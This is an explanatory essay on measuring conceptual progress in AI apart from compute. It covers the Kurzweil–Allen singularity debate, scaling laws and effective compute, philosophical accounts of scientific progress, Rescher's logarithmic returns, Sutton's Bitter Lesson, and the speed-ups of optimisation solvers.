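# Is understanding of artificial intelligence accelerating? Measuring conceptual progress apart from computing power and brain scanning

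## Where the question comes from and the terms it needs

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do things people do by thinking, such as translating, playing chess, writing programs or proving theorems. These systems have improved very quickly since the early 2010s, while their developers have used far more computing power to build them. The improvement therefore has at least two possible sources. Researchers may have found better ideas about how intelligent behaviour works, or they may have run much the same ideas on bigger machines. Both have clearly happened, but people disagree about how much each contributed and whether the ideas are arriving faster than they used to.

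The disagreement is older than current AI systems. Its best-known exchange took place in October 2011 between the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil and Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who wrote with a colleague, Mark Greaves. They argued about the "singularity", a hypothetical point at which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and change becomes too fast to follow. Kurzweil expected it around 2045. Their dispute about the date rested on a more useful question, whether knowledge of how minds work advances as fast as the machines people use to study and imitate them.

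### Kurzweil's accelerating returns

*The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) begins with hardware. Kurzweil took 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century and plotted their speed per thousand dollars on a logarithmic chart. Growth by a constant percentage would give a straight line on such a chart, but the points curved upwards. Speed for a given price had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by the time he wrote. Kurzweil called this "double" exponential growth, meaning that the growth rate was also growing. He argued that this happens because better computers help engineers design the next ones. Any single technology, such as the vacuum tube, eventually reaches its limits and its curve flattens, but then another technology takes over.

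Kurzweil also wrote the argument down as a small model, in which the acceleration comes from rising spending on computing rather than from feedback from knowledge. Let V be computing power per unit of cost and W be knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V. Knowledge therefore grows at a rate proportional to itself, which is ordinary exponential growth at a fixed percentage. Growth becomes faster than this only when he adds N, the money that society spends on computing, and lets N grow exponentially too. Knowledge then grows at a rate proportional to N × W, so its percentage growth rises along with the spending. W covers only knowledge of how to build computers, and nothing in the equations represents knowledge of how thinking works.

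Kurzweil called hardware "necessary but not sufficient" and looked to the human brain for the rest. He wanted to scan it in fine detail, work out what each region does, and copy its methods. In *ONE HALF AN ARGUMENT*, his July 2001 reply on Edge to the virtual-reality pioneer Jaron Lanier, he wrote that the price-performance of processors was doubling in about a year, as were the speed, cost-effectiveness and bandwidth of brain scanning. He put the doubling time for software development productivity at about six years, which works out at roughly 12% growth a year, against 100% for the other two.

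The software figure was Kurzweil's personal estimate, based on forty years of writing programs. He said that teams of three or four people were doing in a few months what 25 years earlier would have taken a dozen or more people a year or more. He also compared a speech-recognition package sold for 5,000 dollars in 1985, which had a vocabulary of 1,000 words, with one sold for 50 dollars in 2001, which had 100,000 words and was much more accurate. That comparison doesn't isolate software, because the later package ran on a far faster computer. Gains in software and hardware are often confused in this way, which makes the whole subject hard. Even if the six-year figure is right, it is a single doubling time, so it describes software growing steadily, with no sign of speeding up.

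Lanier had already raised a similar worry. According to Kurzweil's Edge reply, Lanier thought memory, processor speed and bandwidth might all grow exponentially while the qualitative side of computing did not.

Academic computer scientists joined the debate after Kurzweil expanded his case into a book, *The Singularity Is Near*, in 2005. Drew McDermott of Yale University published a seven-page critique, *Kurzweil's argument for the success of AI* (2006), in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel responded to both men in *Human-level artificial general intelligence and the possibility of a technological singularity* (2007), which covered self-modifying software, virtual worlds and language acquisition.

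### The complexity brake

In *The Singularity Isn't Near*, published in *MIT Technology Review*, Allen and Greaves (2011) accepted that something like the singularity might happen one day, but expected it to take a very long time. They objected that Kurzweil's law extrapolates from past rates, and that such laws hold "until they don't". More importantly, a faster computer only runs today's software faster. Human-level intelligence would need much better software, and they believed that nobody could write it without first having a deep scientific account of human cognition. They thought science was "just scraping the surface" of such an account.

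They also doubted that such an account could arrive on a schedule. Discovery in neuroscience is irregular, with long stretches of laboratory work and then an insight that nobody predicted, sometimes one that reopens questions scientists had thought settled. They called a second obstacle the complexity brake. As researchers get further into a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge to describe it and their theories become more complicated, so each advance makes the next one harder. Allen and Greaves concluded that progress towards understanding cognition is "fundamentally slowed by the complexity brake".

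If they are right, better brain scanners do not increase understanding proportionately, and may mostly reveal more that needs explaining. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*, a short commentary from the same month, quotes their analogy to simulating a bird's flight, which requires more than a complete diagram of the bird's anatomy because the diagram doesn't show how the parts work together.

*Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* (2015), by the forecasting research group AI Impacts, lays the argument out step by step. It lists three ways to get the software: understand the brain in detail, duplicate a brain from a scan, or build something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought all three were unlikely by 2045. They thought that duplicating a brain would still require knowing how its parts behave, and that AI research was neither close to success nor improving exponentially. AI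 Impacts found that the article gave too little support for readers to judge these claims, and that judging them would require comparable measures of achievement and rates of progress in brain science and AI. That seems right, and it applies to Kurzweil's argument too. He had a century of data on hardware, but only examples and a personal estimate for progress in understanding intelligence.

Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, distinguishes the complexity brake from ordinary diminishing returns. With diminishing returns, successive improvements to a method shrink. For example, if each generation of a system adds half of what the previous one added, the total never exceeds double the starting level. The complexity brake arises from the subject matter, because the remaining problems may get harder faster than methods improve, even if methods improve exponentially.

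### Kurzweil's rejoinder

Kurzweil replied within about a week. In *Kurzweil responds* (2011), he complained that Allen had cited only the 2001 essay and ignored the arguments of the 2005 book. He said he had written that book to answer objections, including the claim that "software is stuck in the mud" while hardware races ahead.

*Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), a blog post that leans towards Allen, quotes both sides at length. Kurzweil answered the objection that his law is not a physical law by comparing it to thermodynamics. Nobody can predict the path of one gas molecule, yet the gas as a whole behaves very predictably, and he thought the same held for individual research projects and the overall trend. He said the warning that trends run "until they don't" applied to a single technology, such as the vacuum tube, and that when it reached its limits, pressure grew to find the next.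 He also cited the mathematician Martin Grötschel's figures on how much faster optimisation problems could be solved because of better algorithms.

The thermodynamic analogy is reasonable for hardware, where the overall trend has been recorded, but it doesn't help predict progress in understanding AI, because nobody had produced a comparable series of measurements to extrapolate.

In his most interesting reply, Kurzweil rejected the idea, which he took to be Allen's, that every structure and neural circuit in the brain is unique. He argued that such a design would take hundreds of trillions of bytes to write down, but the brain cannot contain more design information than the genome that specifies it, which he put at tens of millions of bytes. He concluded that the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections must come from massive repetition of a much smaller number of patterns.

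This limits how long the recipe for a brain can be, but not necessarily how hard a brain is to understand. A short recipe can produce something very hard to explain. In modern AI, for example, a fairly short program can train a network with billions of adjustable numbers, and the people who wrote every line of the program may still be unable to say how the trained network does a particular task. Kurzweil granted that experience and learning add a great deal of information beyond the genome, in both brains and AI systems.

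Despite their dispute, Kurzweil and Allen both assumed that building superhuman machines would require understanding the brain. Kurzweil denied that he wanted to simulate a whole brain without understanding it, and said that researchers would need to learn in detail how types of neuron work and how the brain's modules connect. In a less famous reply published on 13 October, *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, Cannon (2011) rejected this assumption, arguing that people can model and simulate systems they do not understand, so superhuman machines need not wait for a theory of the mind.

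Cannon was thinking of scanned brains, but the developers of the systems that went on to do best trained large networks on enormous collections of text and other data. Kurzweil had listed a similar approach in 2001, when he imagined neural networks learning from all the world's literature, though he thought copying the brain was the more compelling plan. Allen and Greaves were wrong that capable software would require a deep prior science of cognition. Their mistake doesn't refute the complexity brake as a claim about understanding, because machines can become very capable while the explanation of intelligence proceeds slowly.

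### Compute, training and scaling laws

To go further than Kurzweil and Allen did, we need quantities to measure. Most of today's AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets these parameters by running the network on many examples, measuring how far its outputs are from the desired ones, and adjusting the parameters slightly to reduce the error. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks used to score and compare systems.

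Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a system. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two numbers. Training the usual kind of language model takes roughly six FLOP per parameter per token, where a token is a word or part of a word. A small model with 1 billion parameters, trained on 20 billion tokens, therefore takes about 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰ = 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would need about 33 hours at full speed. Compute grows when chips get cheaper, which is the trend Kurzweil plotted, and when developers spend more.

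A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's error to its compute, size and data. In its simplest form, with compute alone,

error = E + a × C^(−b)

where C is training compute, E is the error that would remain however much compute one used, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. Suppose b is 0.05, an invented value. Multiplying compute by ten then removes about 11% of the error above E, and another tenfold increase removes about 11% of what is left. Improvements of equal proportion cost ten times more each time. The formula can be very useful for planning a training run without explaining why error falls in this way.

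Software progress is everything other than added compute that lets a system reach a given performance, including better algorithms and better data. Researchers usually measure it by the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which an innovation cuts the compute needed for the same performance. If an old method needs 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP to reach some benchmark score and a new one needs 3 × 10²⁰, the new method's gain is 3.

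Effective compute is actual training compute, C, multiplied by the gain from software progress, g. If g is 3, a developer who uses the new method with 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP gets the same result as the old method would have given with 27 × 10²⁰ FLOP. In the scaling law, g × C replaces C. This assumes for simplicity that g is the same at every scale, though some innovations may save little compute on a small model and a great deal on a large one.

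### Steady growth and acceleration

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the compute in the largest training runs quadruples each year, and that software progress cuts the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 3 each year. Effective compute then grows by a factor of 4 × 3 = 12 each year. The table shows this growth over three years. Its last column shows what happens if the yearly software factor rises from 3 to 4 and then to 5 while compute still quadruples each year.

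| Year | Compute | Software gain at 3 times a year | Effective compute | Effective compute if the software factor rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 16 | 9 | 144 | 192 |
| 3 | 64 | 27 | 1,728 | 3,840 |

In the steady case, effective compute multiplies by 12 every year, so its growth rate is constant and its line on a logarithmic chart is straight, even though the yearly increase goes from 11 units in the first year to 1,584 in the third. Acceleration here means a rise in the growth rate itself. The last column shows software progress accelerating, with the yearly multiple rising from 12 to 16 to 20. Acceleration also shortens the halving time, which is the time it takes for the compute needed for a fixed performance to fall by half. With software progress at a factor of 3 a year, the halving time stays at about seven and a half months. At a factor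 of 5, it is just over five months.

Not all writers on the subject use "accelerating" this way. In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil first defines it as "exponentially growing", then argues for the stronger claim that growth is double exponential. Walsh adds that whether intelligence grows exponentially depends on the scale used to measure it, since exponential growth becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

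The trend in total effective compute can also differ from the trend in software progress. If compute grows by a factor of 4 one year, 5 the next and 6 the year after, while the software factor stays at 3, effective compute grows by factors of 12, 15 and 18. That acceleration comes only from developers adding machines faster. If compute growth instead drops from 4 to 2 times a year while the software factor rises from 3 to 5, growth in effective compute slows from 12 to 10 times a year even though software progress is speeding up.

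### Capability, cost and understanding

People who ask whether AI is accelerating may be asking about what systems can do, how efficiently they do it, or how well anyone understands why they work. These often improve together, but they don't have to. A laboratory that runs last year's method on ten times the compute will probably get a more capable system without having learned anything about intelligence. An engineer who tries fifty variations on a training recipe may find one that halves the compute needed, but have no idea why it works. A mathematician's explanation of why a ten-year-old method works may improve understanding without immediately changing any benchmark score.

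Walsh wrote in 2016 that the impressive recent results in speech and image recognition had come largely from bigger data sets and deeper networks, while improvements to the learning algorithms themselves were "hard won".

The answer to "is it accelerating?" can therefore differ for each. Capability could improve faster because investors are increasing their spending faster, while the computation needed for a fixed result keeps falling at the same rate and understanding slows down under something like Allen and Greaves's brake. For this reason, Kurzweil and Allen failed to address each other's arguments in much of their 2011 exchange. Kurzweil's best data concerned the price of calculation and Allen's doubts concerned understanding, yet both men were using them to forecast capability. Benchmarks give at least a rough measure of capability, and compute-equivalent gain gives one of the computation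 needed, but understanding has no accepted unit.

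## What counts as a gain in understanding and why it is hard to measure

To measure gains in understanding, we first have to decide what counts as one. People in AI were already arguing about this in the 1980s. In his preface to *Artificial Intelligence*, a 1988 special issue of the American scholarly journal *Daedalus*, the editor Stephen Graubard distinguished between the field's practical results and how much it had taught anyone about the mind. Most people accepted that expert systems, which are programs that apply rules gathered from human specialists, were a technological breakthrough, but they disagreed about whether these programs had contributed much to science.

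Philosophers have a similar dispute about science in general, and their answers give different verdicts on AI.

### Four accounts of scientific progress

*Scientific Progress*, by the philosopher Finnur Dellsén, introduces the problem with the history of the atom. John Dalton thought atoms were indivisible. J.J. Thomson then found electrons inside them, Ernest Rutherford found a nucleus, and Niels Bohr explained why hydrogen gives off radiation only at certain wavelengths. Few people would want to undo any of these steps, but all four theories are strictly speaking false, so progress can't simply mean discovering true theories.

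Karl Popper's answer was that a false theory can be closer to the truth than the one it replaces. This proved difficult to make precise. In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller showed that Popper's definition could not rank one false theory above another, which was the main thing people needed it for. Ilkka Niiniluoto and others then tried a definition based on similarity. Imagine a list of every way the world might be, C₁, C₂ and so on, only one of which is actual. A theory T gets a score between 0 and 1, written Tr(T, Cᵢ), for how well it matches each possibility. Its closeness to the truth is its score against the actual one. Scientists don't know which possibility is actual, so they can only estimate this by weighting each score by the probability of that possibility, given their evidence E:

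expected closeness to the truth = Σ Pr(Cᵢ | E) × Tr(T, Cᵢ)

Miller objected that the scores depend on the language used to describe the possibilities. The same change of theory can be progress in one language and a step backwards in another.

Thomas Kuhn denied that anyone could compare the truth of theories from before and after a scientific revolution. He looked instead at how well scientists solve the puzzles that arise within their own framework. Larry Laudan developed this into a full account, in which a field progresses when its theories solve more problems, or more important ones, and leave fewer unsolved, as judged by the field's own standards. Some problems are empirical, such as explaining the wavelengths of light that hydrogen emits, and others are conceptual, such as a contradiction between two theories. Laudan thought it an advantage that people can apply this test without knowing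 which theories are true. Alexander Bird thought the test too easy to pass. His example is Nicole Oresme, who believed that hot goat's blood could split diamonds. A theory of how it did so would have solved a problem for Oresme, even though goat's blood does not split diamonds.

Bird proposed in 2007 that science progresses when knowledge accumulates. Knowledge requires a true belief supported by good evidence, so lucky guesses don't qualify. The French scientist René Blondlot believed in "N-rays" because of unreliable observations, and Bird says this would not have been progress even if N-rays had existed. False theories such as Thomson's can still contribute, because they imply weaker claims that are true.

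Dellsén's own account, from 2016, defines scientific progress in terms of understanding instead of knowledge. In his view, science progresses when scientists grasp how to correctly explain or reliably predict more of the world than before. They don't need strong evidence for the theory they use, or even to believe it. Dellsén counts Albert Einstein's 1905 explanation of Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a fluid, as progress, although it used a theory of heat that was still speculative. By contrast, a researcher who finds that births outside Berlin's hospitals rise along with the local stork population has learned a fact but doesn't understand anything better.

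### One unexplained improvement, judged four ways

An improvement that nobody can explain is a useful test of the four accounts. In 2020 Noam Shazeer of Google changed the function inside certain layers of a language model so that it multiplied one set of numbers by another. He resized the layers to keep the number of parameters and the amount of calculation about the same. Several versions predicted text better than the original, which Shazeer credited to "divine benevolence" without offering an explanation. Many developers have since adopted one of these versions.

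On the closeness-to-truth account, whether the new function counts as a gain depends on which theory one scores. Anyone who had believed that the old function was as good as any other replaced a false belief with a true one, which is a small gain. No theory of learning or intelligence got closer to the truth, because Shazeer didn't propose one. The network is arguably itself a representation of language, and the change made it more accurate, but this didn't improve anyone's account of intelligence.

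Laudan would call the change progress because it lowers the error, which solves a problem that researchers recognise. Shazeer also left open why the change works, but researchers who care mostly about benchmark scores will give this new puzzle little weight. Laudan accepts that a field can progress by dismissing an unsolved question as a pseudo-problem. This makes his account risky as a measure, because AI researchers could increase their measured progress by deciding that explanations don't matter.

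Bird would count the result as knowledge once the experiments had established it firmly enough. But he treats understanding as knowledge of causes, and nobody had that here.

Under Dellsén's definition, Shazeer's change is a small gain in understanding, because engineers can now predict that similar models will improve if they make it. Since the definition covers the ability to "explain or predict", a scaling law that forecasts a model's error well would also count, even if it doesn't explain the error. A conceptual gain is narrower. It is a new or better account of how or why something works, so Shazeer's improvement doesn't qualify, but a later explanation of it would.

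### Units, importance and intervals

Even if everyone accepted the narrower definition, gains in understanding would be hard to count because explanations don't come in standard sizes. Researchers can publish one idea as three papers or put three ideas in one. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher instead proposed measuring knowledge as the logarithm of the available information, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nicholas Rescher*. If a field's literature grows from 1,000 documents to 1,000,000, its knowledge on this measure doubles, from 3 to 6. But the logarithm guarantees that exponential growth in information produces only linear growth in knowledge, whatever the documents contain.

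Discoveries also differ enormously in importance. *Quality Retardation* (Rescher 2006) suggests using citations as an approximate guide. But researchers also cite papers to attack them, and fashionable topics attract citations whether or not they deserve them. Judgements of importance can also change a lot over time. In his essay for Daedalus, Seymour Papert recalled that readers took *Perceptrons*, the book he wrote with Marvin Minsky on the limits of simple neural networks, as proof that the whole approach was dead. He said the book had shown much less. Anyone who ranked the ideas in AI by importance in the 1970s would probably have put neural networks far too low.

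Benchmarks share these difficulties, even though they produce numbers. Even as measures of capability, their scores usually support only a ranking. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) points out that claims about the speed of progress need an interval scale, on which each extra unit always represents the same amount of improvement, as degrees Celsius do for temperature.

*AI benchmarking has a y-axis problem*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, illustrates this with FrontierMath, a set of 300 hard mathematics problems. A model whose score rises by 20 percentage points has solved 60 more problems. It may have become much better at mathematics, or it may have acquired one skill that 60 similar problems require. It can also be unclear which of two models is better. One model in Google's Gemini 3 family solved about 60% of the ordinary problems and 5% of the hardest, while another solved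 about 40% and 20%.

Measuring percentage growth requires a scale with a true zero as well as equal intervals, because 20 is twice 10 only if 0 means none. Suppose a test has 200 questions, 100 of them so easy that every model gets them right, and the best models in four successive years answer 110, 120, 135 and 155 questions correctly. Yearly growth rises from about 9% to 13% to 15%. Without the easy questions, the scores are 10, 20, 35 and 55, and yearly growth falls from 100% to 75% to about 57%.

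| Year | Score with easy questions | Growth | Score without them | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 110 | | 10 | |
| 1 | 120 | 9.1% | 20 | 100% |
| 2 | 135 | 12.5% | 35 | 75% |
| 3 | 155 | 14.8% | 55 | 57% |

Progress accelerates on the long test and decelerates on the short one, although the models and their answers are the same. Using points instead of percentages doesn't solve the problem. The yearly gains increase from 10 to 15 to 20 points, but statisticians often convert scores to log-odds, the logarithm of the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones. On the short test, the yearly gains in log-odds are nearly constant at 0.81, 0.77 and 0.82.

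People can disagree about acceleration even when the units are good. In a farming example from an essay published by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, crop yields rise by the same amount each year while their growth rate falls from 1.5% to 1.0%. Some economists call this a slowdown and others call it steady progress. With AI, researchers don't even agree on how many quantities to measure. The *ADELE technical blog*, which is about a method of testing AI, cites three analyses of language models' scores that found one, two and three underlying abilities.

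### Rescher's law of logarithmic returns

Rescher is better known for a claim about effort. In a 1978 book he argued that first-rate discoveries had arrived at a roughly constant rate while the resources devoted to science grew exponentially. Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, explains how Rescher worked backwards from this pattern to a law of logarithmic returns:

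F = a + b × log(Q)

Here F is the number of first-rate discoveries so far, Q is the total effort so far, and a and b are constants. Each tenfold increase in effort adds the same number of first-rate discoveries. The amount of lower-quality work grows faster. Rescher also cited what he called Rousseau's law, that the volume of really important work is the square root of the total (quoted in Furner 2002, *Rousseau's law*).

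Suppose that a field's literature grows by a factor of 100, from 10,000 papers to 1,000,000, and use papers as a rough measure of effort. If the number of important papers is the square root of the total, it grows by a factor of 10, from 100 to 1,000. If the number of first-rate discoveries is the base-10 logarithm of the total, it grows only from 4 to 6. Counting all papers would therefore show much faster growth than counting only major discoveries.

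In *Technological Escalation and the Exploration Model of Natural Science*, Rescher (1996) explains the law by comparing science to exploration. Scientists begin with what they can observe under ordinary conditions and then move to extreme temperatures, pressures and energies. At each level of technology, they eventually make the major discoveries available to them, and getting to the next level costs much more. Very large training runs may play a similar role in AI, since some network behaviour appears only at scale.

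Cotton-Barratt thinks this explanation covers only a limited range of fields, and offers a more general one. If a field contains many separate problems whose difficulty varies over several orders of magnitude, and researchers tend to solve the easier ones first, returns will be roughly logarithmic. If the problems take 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 units of effort, for example, each takes ten times as much as the last. He expects the pattern to fail at the very beginning and end of a field.

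*Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research* (Wagner-Döbler, 2001) tested the law on publication data from nineteenth-century mathematics and physics. The logarithm fitted both fields except in their early phases, when a square root fitted better. The similarity between the fields counts against expensive instruments as the whole explanation of diminishing returns, because nineteenth-century mathematicians didn't need any. Progress also came in irregular cycles, so a few good years in AI wouldn't show much about the long-run trend. However, the study counted first-rate contributors, and Cotton-Barratt questions how well their number represents progress.

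A more basic problem with the evidence is that "first-rate" is partly a relative term. The blogger Scott Alexander argued in Slate Star Codex's *Is Science Slowing Down?* (2018) that people should expect constant progress from exponentially growing inputs. He imagined ten early psychologists producing ten insights that each deserve a page in an introductory textbook, and asked whether 100,000 psychologists today should produce 100,000 of them. They clearly shouldn't, but partly because no introductory textbook has 100,000 pages. If historians pick the ten best discoveries of every decade, they will find ten per decade even if science is speeding up. Rescher's law is therefore a good reason to distrust counts of papers, but weaker evidence that understanding grows at a constant rate.

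### The residual method

A different approach avoids counting ideas at all. It measures the total improvement, subtracts the part that more resources can account for, and treats the remainder as progress in ideas. Economists have used this method since the 1950s. National output grows partly because there are more workers and more machines, and Robert Solow published a way of separating their contribution from technical change in 1957:

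residual = output growth − α × capital growth − (1 − α) × labour growth

Here α is the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital. Suppose α is 0.3, output grows by 4%, capital by 3% and labour by 1%. Capital accounts for 0.9 percentage points of the growth and labour for 0.7, which leaves a residual of 2.4. Solow applied the method to the United States between 1909 and 1949 and attributed about seven-eighths of the growth in output per hour worked to technical change. Moses Abramovitz, who had found a similarly large residual a year earlier, called it a measure of ignorance about the causes of growth. The residual included inventions, better education, better management, errors in the data and anything else economists had left out.

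In statistical studies of published AI models, researchers generally estimate how much the extra compute would have improved performance with unchanged methods, then attribute the rest to software progress. Suppose that a new model uses 100 times as much compute as an old one and scores 6 points higher on some scale. If every tenfold increase in compute adds 2 points, compute accounts for 4 of them. Getting the other 2 from compute alone would have taken another tenfold increase, so the compute-equivalent gain is 10. But if a tenfold increase adds 2.5 points, only 1 point is left over and the gain falls to about 2.5. If it adds 3 points, compute accounts for the whole improvement and there has been no software progress. A fairly small mistake about the returns to compute can therefore greatly change the estimate.

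The AI residual is as much of a mixture as Solow's. It includes cleaner data, tuning, bug fixes and training questions that resemble the test, none of which needs a new idea about intelligence. It also leaves out some ideas. If engineers work out how to train one model on 10,000 chips, the benefit counts as extra compute, and an explanation that improves no model doesn't count at all, however good it is. AI researchers do have a big advantage over economists because they can rerun an old method on a new machine, while economists can't rerun the American economy of 1909 with the machinery of 1949.

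### The Bitter Lesson

The most influential argument that compute deserves most of the credit for progress in AI is a short essay by Rich Sutton, a leading researcher in reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn by trial and error. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues that over 70 years the most effective methods have been general ones that use more computation. According to the essay, researchers keep trying to build their own knowledge into AI systems, which helps at first, but then the improvement levels off and a breakthrough comes from people who scale up search or learning instead.

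Sutton draws examples from several fields. In 1997 a computer beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching enormous numbers of moves, which dismayed researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. The same thing happened in Go about 20 years later. In a 1970s speech recognition competition, statistical methods beat programs with built-in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Computer vision researchers replaced hand-designed ways of detecting edges and shapes with neural networks. Econlib's *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026* adds language models, whose performance has tracked scale more reliably than clever design.

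If Sutton is right, AI systems could improve greatly while researchers learned little about how intelligence works. He seems comfortable with this. He considers the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and tells researchers to stop looking for simple ways to think about them. Three decades earlier, Papert warned in a Daedalus essay against being satisfied with a general mechanism. He compared that to trying to learn what a tiger looks like from how life began.

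Other researchers have questioned Sutton's history. Michael Nielsen, a scientist and writer, notes that Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Kasparov, examined about 200 million positions a second but judged them using roughly 8,000 features. Many of these drew on expert knowledge of chess, such as the value of a rook behind a pawn that might soon capture another pawn. DeepMind's later AlphaZero needed no such features and learned by playing against itself, which supports Sutton's view of the long run. But Nielsen guesses that the same approach would have lost badly to Deep Blue in 1997. He also thinks human insight into algorithms has done far more than faster chips to improve the factoring of whole numbers.

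The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *A Better Lesson*, replied that human ingenuity had only moved elsewhere. Convolutional networks, which drove the great advances in image recognition, work well because their designers built in the idea that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. A network that had to learn this from examples would need many orders of magnitude more computation. People also design the networks, choose how to train them and label the data. Brooks thinks a fair account has to include all this work.

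Even Sutton's account depends on ideas. He writes that speech recognition improved when computation became plentiful "and a means was found to put it to good use". More compute alone wouldn't have turned a hand-written list of rules about speech sounds into a good speech recogniser. Learning by self-play was also a discovery about learning, even though it contained no knowledge of chess. Sutton makes a good case that general ideas outlast specialised ones, but this doesn't show that compute produced the progress without ideas.

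His argument also exposes a weakness in the residual method. Suppose an old method scores 50 on a small computer and 55 on a large one, while a new method scores 40 on the small computer and 80 on the large one. Changing both the method and the computer raises the score from 50 to 80, a gain of 30 points. If the computer is upgraded first, compute adds 5 points and the new method adds 25. If the method is changed first, it lowers the score by 10 points and compute then adds 40. Both calculations are correct, so there is no single right way to divide the credit.

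### What a good measure would have to do

To isolate the effect of an idea, researchers should compare the old and new methods at several scales, using the same amount of compute for both at each scale. They also need to hold the data fixed, or they may mistake a better collection of text for a better method. If the new idea is itself a way of choosing data, both methods should start from the same raw collection.

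These controls show how much a change helped performance, but not how much it matters to the field. A simple count gives a minor adjustment the same weight as learning by self-play. Any weighting needs to apply the same standard to every period and should allow time for the importance of recent ideas to become clear.

The hardest requirement is to distinguish explanation from performance. One way is to test predictions made before an experiment is run. Researchers who understand why a change works should be able to predict which networks it will help, roughly how much, and where it will fail. Their predictions should also be more accurate than those made by extending a past trend. Shazeer's experiment held compute and data fixed and found a real improvement, but he had no explanation on which to base such predictions.

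## Tests that change the program and keep the machine fixed

The simplest way to separate ideas from computing power is to run an old program and a new one on the same machine. Any difference in speed then comes from the programs. Running the same program on an old machine and a new one measures the improvement in hardware. If the new program is 50 times faster on the same machine, and the new machine runs the same program 20 times faster, replacing both should make the work about 50 × 20 = 1,000 times faster.

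That multiplication assumes that the new program gains as much from the new machine as the old program did. Researchers can check this only by running all four combinations of program and machine, which requires working copies of old software and often old computers too. They also need exactly stated problems whose answers anyone can verify. Most of this evidence therefore comes from optimisation, logic and board games, and evidence from neural networks is recent.

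### A problem solved 43 million times faster

The best-known figure comes from linear programming, a way of finding the best plan when costs and limits are simple sums. A company might use it to decide how much of each product to make with its machines and materials. Martin Grötschel, whose figures Kurzweil used in his reply to Allen, described a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and methods of 1988. In 2003 it took about a minute. PCAST's *Designing a Digital Future* (2010), a report by the council of scientists that advises the US president, attributes a factor of about 1,000 to faster processors and about 43,000 to better algorithms, for a combined speedup of about 43 million.

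The 82-year figure probably rests on an experiment described in Bixby's *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (2017). In November 2002, Robert Bixby, a founder of the companies behind the leading commercial solvers CPLEX and Gurobi, started the 1988 version of CPLEX on a problem with nearly 1.6 million variables, using a Pentium 4 computer. It finished after 29.8 days. On the same machine, the 1997 version took 1.5 hours and the 2003 version took 59.1 seconds, about 43,500 times faster than the 1988 version. Multiplying 29.8 days by 1,000 gives about 82 years. The software factor was therefore measured, but the running time on a 1988 computer appears to be an extrapolation. A computer from 1988 probably couldn't have held the problem in memory.

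Even a careful measurement of one problem is weak evidence, because people tend to quote the example that improved most. On Grötschel's problem, the 2003 version of CPLEX was about 90 times faster than the 1997 version. Bixby's broader tests showed much smaller gains. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) reports that the average speed-up on 677 linear programs between 1997 and 2001 was 2.3, although it was over 20 for the largest problems.

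The presidential advisers nevertheless concluded that in many areas algorithms had improved performance far more than processors had. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, object that the advisers had data only on linear solvers, which may not be typical. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) points out that Bixby was chief executive of Gurobi when he analysed the progress of solvers, so he had a commercial incentive to find a lot of progress. It adds that his method may have understated progress, because he stopped timing the early solvers on problems they couldn't finish.

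### Twenty years of solvers

Koch and colleagues had less reason to favour one answer, and they tested far more problems. They ran solvers from around 2001 and 2020 on the same modern desktop computer. For each problem they compared the fastest old solver with the fastest new one, since a user would want whichever worked best. They measured the hardware improvement by running a solver from 2000 on both an 870 MHz Pentium III and the modern machine, which was about 20 times faster. In one test, this advantage roughly halved when they kept the modern machine's other processor cores busy.

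The new solvers were about nine times faster on linear programs. They were about 50 times faster on mixed-integer programs, in which some quantities must be whole numbers, such as the number of aircraft an airline flies. Over twenty years, that works out to 22% a year for mixed-integer solvers and about 12% for linear ones, compared with about 16% for hardware.

These averages cover only problems that both generations could solve within a day, so they leave out most of the progress on mixed-integer programs. In a standard collection of 240 such problems, the old solvers failed, even on a modern computer, on 149 that the new ones could solve, typically in under two minutes. There is no good way to turn this into a speed-up, because nobody knows how long the old solvers would have needed. If a researcher stops each run after an hour and counts each failure as an hour, the average speed-up is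 37-fold. With a 24-hour limit it is 335-fold, and if each failure then counts as 100 times the limit, it is 8,125-fold. Mittelmann's *Benchmarking Optimization Software* puts the historic speed-up for mixed-integer programming at one trillion. Totals like this mean little unless the reader knows the problems, the time limit and the starting date.

Given 24 hours instead of two, the old solvers solved only 14 more problems, so machines twelve times faster would have helped them little. Koch and colleagues conclude that extra speed mostly makes easy problems quicker to solve, while new algorithms make hard ones solvable.

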